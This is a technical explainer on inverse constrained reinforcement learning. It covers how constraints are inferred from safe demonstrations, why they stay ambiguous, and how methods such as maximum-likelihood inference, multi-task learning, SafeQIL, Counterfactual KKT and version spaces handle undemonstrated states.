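# Uncertainty about constraints learned from demonstrations, and how to plan safely with it

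## Why demonstrations leave constraints uncertain

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy (a way of choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible. Many tasks also have constraints, which are rules that forbid certain states or actions or cap the total cost a policy may incur. When nobody has written the constraints down, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) methods infer them from safe demonstrations, recordings of an agent that obeyed them. But the same recordings usually fit many different sets of rules. A system that allows every doubtful case will eventually break a real rule, but forbidding them all would make it avoid things that are allowed.

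People leave some constraints unwritten because they seem too obvious to state. You wouldn't think to tell a friend making toast in your kitchen not to break the plates (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*). Other rules are hard to put into a formula. The safe gap between merging cars, for example, depends on speed, traffic and weather (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). Still other rules are missing from the simulator in which the system trains. A cartoon in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) shows two bridges with a lion on the shorter one. The simulator has no lion, so a policy trained there takes the short bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the longer one, and a learner can infer from this detour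 that the short bridge is off limits without learning why.

### Hard and cumulative constraints

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit to Altman's work of 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process has states $s$, actions $a$, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward $r(s,a)$. A CMDP adds a cost $k(s,a) \ge 0$ and a budget $\epsilon$. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

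$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t k(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps the agent looks ahead and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards and costs count for less.

With a budget above zero, this is a cumulative constraint. The policy may enter costly states as long as the expected total cost stays within budget, so it may risk a very costly state if the probability of entering it is low enough. A budget of zero makes the constraint hard, because costs cannot be negative and the expected total is zero only if the policy never incurs any. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) states the hard version directly, requiring the constraint to hold with probability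 1 at every time step, so the agent must never enter the set of forbidden states $F$.

A requirement between these two is that the agent stay out of $F$ for the whole run with, say, 99% probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this is not equivalent to a cap on expected cost. Suppose each step in a hazard zone costs 1 and there is no discounting. One robot enters the zone in 1% of runs and stays for 50 steps. Another enters in half of all runs and leaves after one step. Both have an expected cost of 0.5, so a cap on expected cost can't distinguish them, although the second robot is fifty times as likely to enter the zone. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever entering the zone is at most the expected number of steps spent inside. A tight enough cap on that expected number therefore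 also caps the probability, though sometimes far more strictly than intended.

### From behaviour to a constraint

In the usual ICRL setting, the learner knows the reward, has a set of safe demonstrations, can model or simulate the environment, and has to infer only the constraint. Knowing the reward is a big assumption. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers make it because many pairs of reward and constraint could explain the same behaviour, and fixing the reward removes half of the ambiguity. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lists it among the field's restrictive assumptions, along with the assumption that every demonstration comes from the same type of expert. Its method groups the demonstrations and learns separate reward weights for each group, as well as constraints that all the groups share.

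One reason to learn a constraint rather than subtract a penalty from the reward is that a penalty that fits one environment may be too small in another. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the shortest path earns 10, the second-shortest earns 9, and the expert always takes the second-shortest. Either a penalty slightly above 1 on the shortest path or a rule forbidding that path would explain this choice. But if the second-shortest path earns a little less in a new environment, the penalty may no longer outweigh the difference. The agent would then take the path the expert avoided, whereas the rule would still forbid it.

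Suppose a small map has three routes to a goal. Route A takes 4 steps and passes through cell a, route B takes 6 and passes through cell b, and route C takes 10 and passes through cell c. Each step has a reward of −1, and every other cell is known to be allowed. The expert takes route B. Which cells are forbidden?

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the question a probabilistic form on which much later work builds. They assume a noisy expert who prefers trajectories with more reward but does not always pick the best one. If the forbidden set is $F$, the probability that the expert follows trajectory $\tau$ is

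$$P(\tau \mid F) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}_F(\tau)}{Z(F)}, \qquad Z(F)=\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')}\,\mathbb{1}_F(\tau').$$

$R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the trajectory. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_F(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory stays out of $F$ and 0 otherwise. The expert chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and approaches optimal behaviour as $\beta$ grows. This is the maximum-entropy model, and the formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. The probability of several independent demonstrations is the product of their individual probabilities.

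The reward of the demonstrated route is fixed, so a candidate forbidden set can raise the likelihood only by shrinking $Z(F)$, that is, by ruling out routes the expert could otherwise have taken. The map has four candidates that leave cell b open:

| Forbidden set | Open routes | Probability of B if β = 1 | Probability of B for a perfect optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | 0.119 | 0 |
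| {c} | A, B | 0.119 | 0 |
| {a} | B, C | 0.982 | 1 |
| {a, c} | B | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding a raises the probability of what the expert did about eightfold. Forbidding c hardly changes it.

Realistic problems have too many routes to list, so ICRL algorithms alternate between two updates. The first trains a policy to maximise reward under the current estimate of the constraint. The second compares that policy's trajectories with the demonstrations and moves the estimate towards forbidding places that only the policy visits. Anwar and colleagues represent the estimate as a neural network that scores each state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), with an extra term that pushes scores towards 1 to avoid forbidding more than necessary. The two updates repeat until the policy behaves like the expert. On the map, the policy takes route A in the first round because it earns the most reward.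 The expert did not take A, so the algorithm forbids a. In the second round the policy takes B, as the expert did, and the algorithm stops without evaluating c.

### Why more than one answer fits

Under a hard constraint, everything a safe demonstration visits is allowed. (A cumulative constraint supports a weaker conclusion, because the expert may have used some of the budget on those visits.) If we know only that the demonstration on the map is safe, we can conclude only that cell b is allowed, so all four forbidden sets in the table remain possible.

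To narrow the possibilities further, the learner has to use the fact that the expert wanted reward. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, reason that if the expert is optimal, any path that earns more reward and obeys the known rules must break an unknown one, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. Route A earns more reward than B because it is two steps shorter, so a must be forbidden, and only {a} and {a, c} remain possible. Zhang and colleagues still use this principle. They learn a model of the environment from the demonstrations, use it to generate nearby trajectories with higher reward, and treat those as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour. This way, nobody has to carry out an unsafe action to collect data.

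The same reasoning reveals nothing about route C, which is four steps longer than B. An optimal expert would ignore it whether or not c was forbidden. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) likewise distinguishes paths better than the expert's, which must break a constraint, from worse paths, which give no sign of one. For ties, the paper's informal account treats an equally good path that the expert didn't take as a violation, while its formal conditions require extra cost only for actions that are strictly better. The formal version seems safer, since an expert facing a tie may just pick one.

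How certain we can be about *a* depends on how good the expert is. Chou and colleagues allow for experts whose cost may exceed the optimum by up to a known fraction. A path then certainly breaks a rule only if its cost is lower than the expert's by more than that margin. If the expert on the map could be as much as 50% worse than optimal, the best allowed path might take 4 steps rather than the expert's 6, so *a* is undecided again.

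A lower-cost path also shows only that something along it is forbidden. Route A has a single doubtful cell, but a longer path may have dozens. Chou and colleagues therefore vary short stretches of a demonstration and hold the rest fixed, which narrows down where the forbidden cell can be. They also tested a 5-by-5 grid, which has $2^{25}$, or about 33.6 million, possible forbidden sets. Four safe demonstrations cut these to 256, and adding the inference from lower-cost paths cut them to 3. The three sets differ over two cells, and no further task could tell them apart, because no lower-cost path on the grid runs through just one of the two. The ambiguity remained even in this unusually favourable case, with a tiny grid, known costs and optimal demonstrations.

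Kim and colleagues point out that if two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. They say the answer would be unique if the learner had as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, with each policy giving up some reward because of the constraint and none being a mixture of the others. For a 5-by-5 grid with eight moves per cell, that means 200 policies. They call exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems" and aim instead for a learner that is at least as safe as the expert and earns at least as much reward. That aim is sensible as long as the task stays the same. An agent on the map takes route B whether the constraints are {a} or {a, c}, so it doesn't need to know about c.

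Repeated trips can provide evidence about c if the expert sometimes errs. With $\beta = 1$ and c open, the expert would take route C about 1.8% of the time, so a hundred trips along B with none along C would make {a, c} about six times as likely as {a}. This evidence depends entirely on the assumed error rate, and a perfect optimiser would provide none, however many trips it made. Ruling out an unused route never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations, so, as Scobee and Sastry observe, a learner free to choose any forbidden set maximises that likelihood by forbidding everything it has not seen. They avoid this by adding constraints one at a time and stopping when the gain becomes small. This favours minimal constraints, the smallest forbidden sets that explain the behaviour, but it can miss real rules. In their test on a 9-by-9 grid, the task was to get from the bottom-left corner to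 the bottom-right. The method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because almost nobody would make that move on this task anyway.

Even a well-supported constraint may not be quite the one people had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that learning constraints from demonstrations recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, which can differ greatly from the states in which failure has already happened. For example, a heavy truck may be unable to stop on the stretch of road just before a wall, while a bicycle still could. A constraint learned from the truck would keep the bicycle away from a stretch of road it could safely use.

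### Two errors and two kinds of uncertainty

An agent acting on an inferred constraint can either violate the true constraint, by doing something it forbids, or over-restrict itself, by avoiding something it allows and losing reward as a result. Kim and colleagues criticise earlier methods for over-restriction because those methods forbid everything the expert did not do, even though only some of it was unsafe, and the resulting constraints are likely to transfer badly to a new task.

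Methods that miss fewer constraints tend to infer more false ones, and vice versa. Scobee and Sastry also tried their method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, treating the floor as a grid of one-foot squares. The method detected the obstacle but missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly flagged three others. A looser stopping rule would have caught more of the obstacle, at the risk of more false alarms. The missed squares did little harm here because the flagged ones already made the whole obstacle an unlikely place to walk, but they might have mattered with a different start and goal.

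Researchers also distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. For example, a robot on a wet floor may slide into a forbidden cell even though it knows where the cell is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and Liu and colleagues locate it in the states and actions outside what the learner has seen. A learner can confuse the two. An expert in a slippery world will sometimes slide into a forbidden cell, and a learner that treats every visited cell as allowed will wrongly conclude that this one is too. Nothing on the map is random, so the uncertainty about cell c is epistemic. The right observation would show whether it is forbidden, but more trips along B by an optimal expert would not.

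Now suppose route B closes. Cell a is forbidden, so the only way left to the goal is the 10-step route C through cell c, which appears in no demonstration. The expert's behavior is consistent with both {a} and {a, c} as the forbidden set, so the agent must decide whether to use route C without knowing whether c is forbidden. It will give up the goal unnecessarily if it stays where it is and only a is forbidden, but it will violate a constraint if it takes route C and c is forbidden too.

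## What to assume about states the demonstrations never reached

An optimal expert's trips along route B don't show whether cell c is forbidden, no matter how many there are. A learner that has to label every cell therefore needs a default for undemonstrated states, meaning those that appear in no demonstration. One option is to forbid all of them, and another is to forbid only those that explain why the expert gave up reward. On the map, the first default forbids a and c, and the second forbids only a.

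### Forbidding everything undemonstrated

If actions have predictable outcomes and the expert was safe, an agent that stays within the demonstrated states can't violate a hard constraint. This holds even if the learner doesn't know the reward or whether the expert was good at the task. Forbidding every other state also makes the demonstrations at least as likely as any other forbidden set would. If the learner knows nothing about the constraint's shape, the demonstrated states are the only ones that every constraint consistent with the demonstrations permits.

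This rule causes problems when the task changes. Once route B closes, an agent that follows it stays where it is, whatever cell c contains. A language model that refused every unfamiliar request would have the same problem. CoCoRL, a method by Lindner and colleagues, also permits mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours, but Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited to replaying what experts did may perform very badly on a new task. The rule also can't be applied literally in continuous spaces, because a robot arm never returns to exactly the recorded positions.

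A test by Anwar and colleagues shows how easily this kind of over-restriction can go unnoticed. They learned a constraint from a simulated walking robot that had to stay out of one region, then applied it to two other agents: a simpler robot with a different reward, and the original robot with two legs disabled. For comparison, they did the same with two simpler methods that learn to tell the expert's behaviour from other behaviour. With the constraints from these two methods, the new agents committed no violations, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint, even though that agent's runs ended at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the two methods had forbidden too much. One of them had done as well as the researchers' own method on the original task, so its results there gave no sign of the problem.

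### Forbidding only what explains the expert's choices

Scobee and Sastry build up the forbidden set one piece at a time. Each candidate is a single state, a single action or a single feature of the environment. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with no unknown constraints and compute how likely a noisy expert would be to take each trajectory.
2. For every candidate that no demonstration touches, add up the probability of all trajectories that run into it at least once.
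3. Pick the candidate with the largest total, and compute how much closer the predicted behaviour would come to the demonstrations if it were forbidden.
4. If the gain is above a threshold, forbid the candidate and go back to step 2 with the new probabilities. Otherwise stop.

The algorithm measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and demonstrated trajectories have the same distribution. On the map, where every demonstration follows route B, the divergence is $-\ln P(B \mid F)$.

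With $\beta = 1$ and nothing forbidden, route A has 87.9% of the probability, B has 11.9% and C has 0.2%. Forbidding $a$ removes far more probability than forbidding $c$, so the algorithm tests $a$ first. Forbidding $a$ would reduce the divergence from 2.13 to 0.018, a gain well above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments. In the second round only $c$ is left. Forbidding it would reduce the divergence to zero, but the gain of 0.018 is below the threshold, so the algorithm stops with $\{a\}$.

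The algorithm leaves c open after a hundred trips along B, just as it does after one, because Scobee and Sastry chose a measure that ignores the size of the dataset. They chose it because a dataset becomes less probable as it grows. Under the noisy-expert model, though, a hundred trips are stronger evidence than one that c is forbidden. With a threshold of 0.01, the algorithm would forbid c after a single trip.

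Picking one candidate at a time avoids a search through every combination. After two rounds, the algorithm has removed at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair of constraints would, and the figure stays above about 63% for any number of rounds. Constraints that fit the demonstrations closely can still be wrong. In the grid-world tests, fewer than ten demonstrations combined with a very low threshold gave an excellent match to the observed behaviour but a high share of false constraints. The algorithm also depends on every demonstration being safe, because a single careless trip through cell a would permanently rule out that cell as a constraint.

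Continuous spaces have too many candidates to check one by one. The neural network of Anwar and colleagues relies instead on a sparsity penalty, the extra term that pushes its scores towards 1 (allowed):

$$R(\theta) = -\delta \sum_{\tau} \big|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big| .$$

Here $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the network's scores along a trajectory, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Forbidding something improves the objective only if the gain in fit exceeds the penalty, so $\delta$ has much the same effect as Scobee and Sastry's threshold. However, the sum covers only the demonstrations and the current policy's trajectories. In regions that neither visits, training does not directly push the network's scores toward allowing or forbidding anything, so the scores there depend on how the network extrapolates.

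On the map, the two defaults lead to different behaviour only once route B closes. The agent with the minimal constraint {a} then enters c, even if c is an open lift shaft. The cautious agent avoids c and gives up the goal, which is unnecessary if c is an ordinary corridor.

The minimal rule is therefore fairly safe when a new task gives the agent reason to visit the same places as the old one, because the expert's detours have already revealed the constraints there. It is most dangerous when a new goal, starting point or set of available routes makes a previously unattractive place worth visiting. To do better than either default, a learner needs information that demonstrations of a single task don't contain.

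### Demonstrations from several tasks

The most direct remedy is to watch experts do other tasks. Suppose a second expert starts next to cell c and wants to reach the other side of it. If this expert walks through c, the cell is allowed. If the expert takes a long detour instead, c is probably forbidden. Chou and colleagues first posed the problem of learning a constraint that several tasks share. Their example was a self-driving car that has to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going.

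Kim and colleagues explain why a single task tends to produce over-restriction. During training, the policy usually has some built-in randomness, so it has a small chance of reaching every state it can get to. The constraint learner can then improve its score by forbidding each state that the expert didn't visit. With $K$ tasks, their method trains one policy per task and looks for a single constraint that best separates all of these policies from the experts:

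$$\max_{c} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ J(\pi^k, c) - J(\pi^k_E, c) \big] .$$

$J(\pi, c)$ is the expected total cost of a policy under constraint $c$, $\pi^k$ is the learner's policy for task $k$, and $\pi^k_E$ is the expert's. The search covers only constraints that all the experts satisfy, so one expert's trip through a cell can mark it as allowed for every task.

The test used a simulated ant robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty, with expert demonstrations for each of ten tasks. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and averaging their outputs or taking the maximum didn't help. That makes sense for the maximum, which keeps every false wall from any of the networks. Training one network on all ten tasks together recovered the walls approximately.

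This is the best-founded of the remedies because the missing information comes from real observations. It still depends on the rules and the workings of the environment staying the same from task to task. Kim and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. The number of tasks it requires grows with the square of task length, but only logarithmically with the number of candidate constraints. The guarantee limits violations on average across tasks, so the agent could enter a lift shaft every time it does a task that comes up once in a thousand, and the average would hardly change.

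Experts on different tasks may also differ in how much risk they accept, so *DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) learns a distribution over how safe a behaviour is instead of a single score. It samples many levels of caution during training, and the user picks one for each new task. The method then evaluates the constraint at that level with a measure such as conditional value at risk, which averages over a chosen worst fraction of cases. It also trains an exploration policy that has no particular goal and visits as wide a range of states as it can within the learned limits. A new task can then start from this policy, which already reaches many safe states.

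In Yoo and Seo's driving test, the learner saw demonstrations of left and right turns at an intersection, then had to reach a new destination through more aggressive traffic. Their method had better safety and success rates than the methods they compared it with. But they had already chosen the four events that could count as dangerous: speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. The learner only had to estimate how often each was allowed to happen, and the true limits were 20%, 20%, 5% and 10%. The researchers therefore supplied much of the missing information. The learned constraint couldn't have included a danger outside their list, such as passing too close to a pedestrian.

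### Distance from the demonstrations

When only one task is available, a learner can assume that states far from the demonstrations are more likely to be forbidden than states nearby. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) does this with positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from examples of one class and unlabelled examples. The demonstrated states are the positive examples, because they are known to be allowed. The unlabelled states come from a policy meant to earn more reward than the expert.

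A trajectory that beats the expert probably breaks a rule somewhere, but most of its states may be fine. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) handled this by training a classifier to separate demonstrated from unlabelled states and then shifting its cut-off. Peng and Billard first pick out the states they can most confidently call forbidden. For each unlabelled state $s$, they compute the average distance to the $k$ nearest demonstrated states:

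$$S(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s' \in \mathrm{kNN}(s)} \mathrm{dist}(s,s') .$$

If $S(s)$ exceeds a threshold $d_r$, the method labels state $s$ as forbidden. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the forbidden and demonstrated states. It keeps forbidden examples from earlier rounds in the training data so that the network still classifies them as forbidden after later rounds.

The threshold $d_r$ moves the method between the two defaults. At $d_r = 0$, the method forbids nearly everything the expert didn't visit, and a high value makes it much more permissive. Peng and Billard admit that choosing $d_r$ is tricky, but argue that a parameter like it is unavoidable because infinitely many constraints fit the data. For a robot with 18 state variables, they set $d_r$ by guessing that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy reached were forbidden. A user who is still trying to discover the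 constraint is unlikely to know that percentage.

The method gives up allowed space in exchange for safety. In a task where a robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders, the version with constrained reinforcement learning broke the true constraint on only 0.47% of steps. It identified 94% of the forbidden space, but only 48% of the space it labelled as forbidden actually was. A version with a different controller broke the constraint on 0.15% of steps, but only 42% of the space it labelled as forbidden was correct.

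When the constraint was a user's unstated personal speed limit, the method's policy broke it on 3.5% of steps, against 28% for the method of Anwar and colleagues. In another test, a robot arm learned to avoid a group of cups and still avoided them after Peng and Billard moved its starting points and goals. But distance from a safe path is a poor guide to some dangers, since a cliff edge may be very close to the path while a large empty room next door is safe.

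Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also treat unfamiliar states with suspicion, without forbidding them. They object to Anwar and colleagues' method of scoring a trajectory by multiplying the safety scores of its steps. A hundred steps that each score 0.99 give a product of only 0.37, and one very unfamiliar step can make a whole trajectory look unsafe. An agent that has entered unfamiliar states then has little reason to return to familiar ones.

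Their method, SafeQIL, works with Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent then learns from a mixture of the task reward $r$ and a penalty for unfamiliarity:

$$R(s,a) = \phi(s)\, r(s,a) + \big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s) .$$

At $\phi = 0.9$, the penalty is about 0.01 and the agent gets 90% of the task reward; at $\phi = 0.1$, the penalty is about 2.1 and it gets only 10%. SafeQIL also lowers the Q-value of an unfamiliar state when it exceeds that of the closest demonstrated state, so a large imagined reward there can't easily draw the agent away from what the expert did.

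Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. They compared SafeQIL with several methods, including VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over constraints. The table gives the average reward per episode, then the average safety cost (lower is better).

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
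| Circle within boundaries | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object with a car | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with an agent that had no constraint. VICRL had lower costs than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but it was much worse at doing the two car tasks. Neither came close to the human demonstrators, who incurred no cost and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three tasks. The cap on Q-values seems to make the results more consistent without making them safer on average. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it on the first task, the average cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0, but the spread across training runs became about five times as wide.

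On the map, a SafeQIL agent could still take route C after B closes if the reward for reaching the goal outweighed the penalty. Liu and colleagues point out that a penalty large enough for the old task may be too small for a new one.

### Synthetic evidence from a learned model

Counterfactual KKT, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, gets its extra information from the assumption that the expert is optimal. Its name comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. Suppose a constraint function $c(s,a)$ is at most zero wherever an action is allowed. At the optimum, each step has a multiplier $\lambda_t \ge 0$ that satisfies

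$$\lambda_t \, c(s_t,a_t) = 0 .$$

The multiplier measures how strongly the constraint restricts the expert. Well inside the allowed region, $c$ is below zero, so $\lambda_t$ must be zero and the constraint has no effect on the expert's choice. If a small change to the expert's actions would have earned more reward, some constraint must have prevented it. The method trains a neural network for $c$ to meet an approximate version of these conditions at every demonstrated step.

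This reveals little about states away from the demonstrations, so the method also generates synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour. It takes a short stretch of a demonstration, adds random noise to the actions and uses its learned model of the environment to predict the result. It scores each alternative by the reward along the way plus an estimate of the reward still to come, because an action with a high immediate reward may leave the agent in a bad position later. If an alternative scores higher than the expert's actions, the network learns to treat the states along it as forbidden.

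Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is valid if the expert is globally optimal, the model is perfect and the estimates of future reward are exact. Even then, the proof shows only that at least one step breaks a rule, while the method raises the average constraint value over the whole stretch. The model is also least reliable away from the demonstrations, which is where the method depends on it most.

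The main comparison was with ICSDICE, a method that Quan and colleagues published in 2024. Both methods learn offline, from a fixed dataset, but ICSDICE also requires collecting data from policies that may have broken the constraint. In five simulated robot tasks, both methods had 50,000 steps of expert data for learning the constraint, and ICSDICE had another 200,000 steps from these riskier policies. Counterfactual KKT still led to 35% to 97% fewer violations. On one task with a walking robot, it averaged 2.8 violating steps per thousand, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE, and earned about 10% less reward.

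It also mapped the forbidden regions more accurately in four mazes. The overlap between the predicted and true regions, measured as shared area divided by combined area, averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE. This comparison doesn't test how well each method judges how much to forbid, because Zhang and colleagues counted the highest-scoring 15% of each maze as forbidden for every method. A separate planning test addressed that more directly. In the Zigzag maze, the share of steps that broke the constraint fell from 21% to 9%, and the agent reached the goal slightly more often.

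However, the method provides no new evidence about cell c on the map. Route C is worse than B, so no alternative that follows C would pass the test, and the network's score for c again depends on extrapolation.

Knowing the form of the constraint can make it possible to infer the status of states the demonstrations never reached. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the forbidden region was everything behind a straight line and that only the line's position was unknown. A single expert trajectory was then enough to estimate the line's position, and therefore the status of every state on either side. For one robot, the estimate was −2.98 and the true value was −3. For another, the estimate was −2.05, which would keep the robot out of a strip it was allowed to use. A version of ICSDICE with the same assumption estimated −3.99 for the second robot, which would let it enter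 a forbidden strip.

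## Keeping every constraint that fits the demonstrations

A learner commits to a single constraint whether it forbids everything undemonstrated or only what explains the expert's detours. On the map with three routes, the first default forbids {a, c} and the second forbids {a}. Both sets fit an optimal expert's trip along route B, so a learner could keep both and treat a cell as settled only if both sets include it or both leave it out.

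This idea comes from concept learning, in which a program learns a general rule from examples. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, proposed keeping every rule consistent with the training data and eliminating any that conflict with a new example. The remaining rules make up the version space. Mitchell applied the method in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy. In constraint learning, the candidate rules are possible forbidden sets and the examples are trajectories.

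### What all the candidates agree on

Let a parameter $\theta$ describe each candidate constraint. For a forbidden box, $\theta$ would list the positions of its sides. A function $g(p,\theta)$ is at most zero if candidate $\theta$ permits the point $p$, and positive if it forbids $p$. If $\Theta$ contains all the candidates the learner considers, the version space is

$$\mathcal{F} = \{\theta \in \Theta : \theta \text{ is consistent with every demonstration}\}.$$

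The guaranteed-safe set contains the points that every remaining candidate permits, and the guaranteed-unsafe set contains the points that every remaining candidate forbids:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{safe}} = \bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}} \{p : g(p,\theta)\le 0\}, \qquad \mathcal{G}_{\text{unsafe}} = \bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}} \{p : g(p,\theta) > 0\}.$$

All other points are undecided, because at least one candidate permits them and at least one forbids them.

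On the map, a trip along B leaves four candidates if the expert was merely safe and two if the expert was also optimal. The table shows which cells each assumption settles:

| Assumption about the expert | Remaining forbidden sets | Guaranteed safe | Guaranteed unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | none, {a}, {c}, {a, c} | b | no cell | a, c |
| Safe and optimal | {a}, {a, c} | b | a | c |

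The safety guarantee holds if the true constraint is among the candidates and the demonstrations are as safe and as good as the learner assumes. The true constraint then passes every test and stays in the version space. If all the remaining candidates permit a point, the true constraint does too, so an agent that stays within the guaranteed-safe set cannot violate it. The proof uses no probabilities, but it fails if either assumption is false.

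### Searching for consistent forbidden sets

The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues divides the space into cells and assigns each cell $z$ an unknown $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. An integer program, meaning a search for whole-number values that satisfy a list of conditions, then looks for values such that

$$\sum_{z \,\in\, \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{lower-cost trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1$$

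for every demonstration and every lower-cost trajectory. On the map, these conditions say that $O(b)=0$ and $O(a)\ge 1$. Neither mentions c.

The method finds lower-cost trajectories by hit-and-run sampling, treating each trajectory as a point in a high-dimensional space. It starts from a trajectory that costs less than the demonstration and obeys the known rules, then repeatedly picks a random direction and moves a random distance along it without leaving the set of such trajectories. The samples eventually cover the set evenly.

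Listing every solution of the integer program would take far too long on a large grid. Chou and colleagues instead test one cell at a time by requiring it to be allowed and running the solver again. If no solution exists, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. Requiring a to be allowed contradicts $O(a)\ge 1$, so a passes this test, whereas c can take either value.

A trajectory eliminates more candidate forbidden sets when fewer of its cells are doubtful. One with ten doubtful cells eliminates only the sets that permit all ten, or 1 in 1,024. One that differs from a safe demonstration in a single cell can eliminate half, so the method varies only short stretches at a time. In the 5-by-5 grid test, the first safe demonstration alone left 262,144 possible forbidden sets, and adding the lower-cost trajectories reduced these to 11,648.

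Labelling cells one at a time loses some information, though. Three candidates remained after that test, and each forbids at least one of the same two cells. Neither cell is guaranteed unsafe, because each has one candidate that permits it. A path through both cells would certainly break a rule, but a planner that avoided only the guaranteed-unsafe cells could choose it.

### What safe demonstrations can reveal at all

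A learner can in principle establish that any allowed state is safe, because some safe demonstration could pass through it. But Chou and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the constraint's shape, a learner can identify only an outer layer of the forbidden set, no thicker than the distance the system can travel in one time step. To be certain that one state on a trajectory is forbidden, the learner must already know that all the others on it are allowed, so the forbidden state must be within one step of an allowed one. If a robot moves at most a metre per step, for example, it can identify at most the outermost metre of a building as forbidden. If the learner works with continuous trajectories, the layer shrinks to the boundary.

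Not knowing the interior may matter little, since a robot that starts outside and takes steps of the same size has to land in the outer layer before it can go deeper. The more serious problem is that the learner often can't identify all of the outer layer either. If the expert minimises path length, a straight stretch of path has no shortcut, so it provides no evidence about what lies beside it. In the 2018 experiments, the guaranteed-unsafe set tended to be much smaller than the true forbidden set, particularly near long straight edges.

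Choosing good features can help a lot. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to cross hilly terrain without entering places where the slope was 0.05 or more. The researchers divided the range of slopes, rather than the terrain, into cells 0.005 wide, and one demonstration was enough to recover the limit exactly. The slopes the robot avoided on one hill were informative about every other hill, but only because the researchers already knew that the constraint depended on slope.

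### Assuming a shape

Without an assumed shape for the forbidden set, only cells that the demonstrations pass through can be guaranteed safe. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) gets around this by assuming a shape, such as a box or a union of several boxes. The solver then searches for the positions of the sides instead of determining whether each cell is safe.

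Suppose a drone must avoid certain heights, and the evidence shows that 2 and 6 metres are allowed while 3 and 5 metres are forbidden. If the forbidden heights form one unbroken band, every height from 3 to 5 metres is guaranteed unsafe, and every height up to 2 metres or from 6 metres up is guaranteed safe. Only the heights between 2 and 3 metres and between 5 and 6 metres remain undecided.

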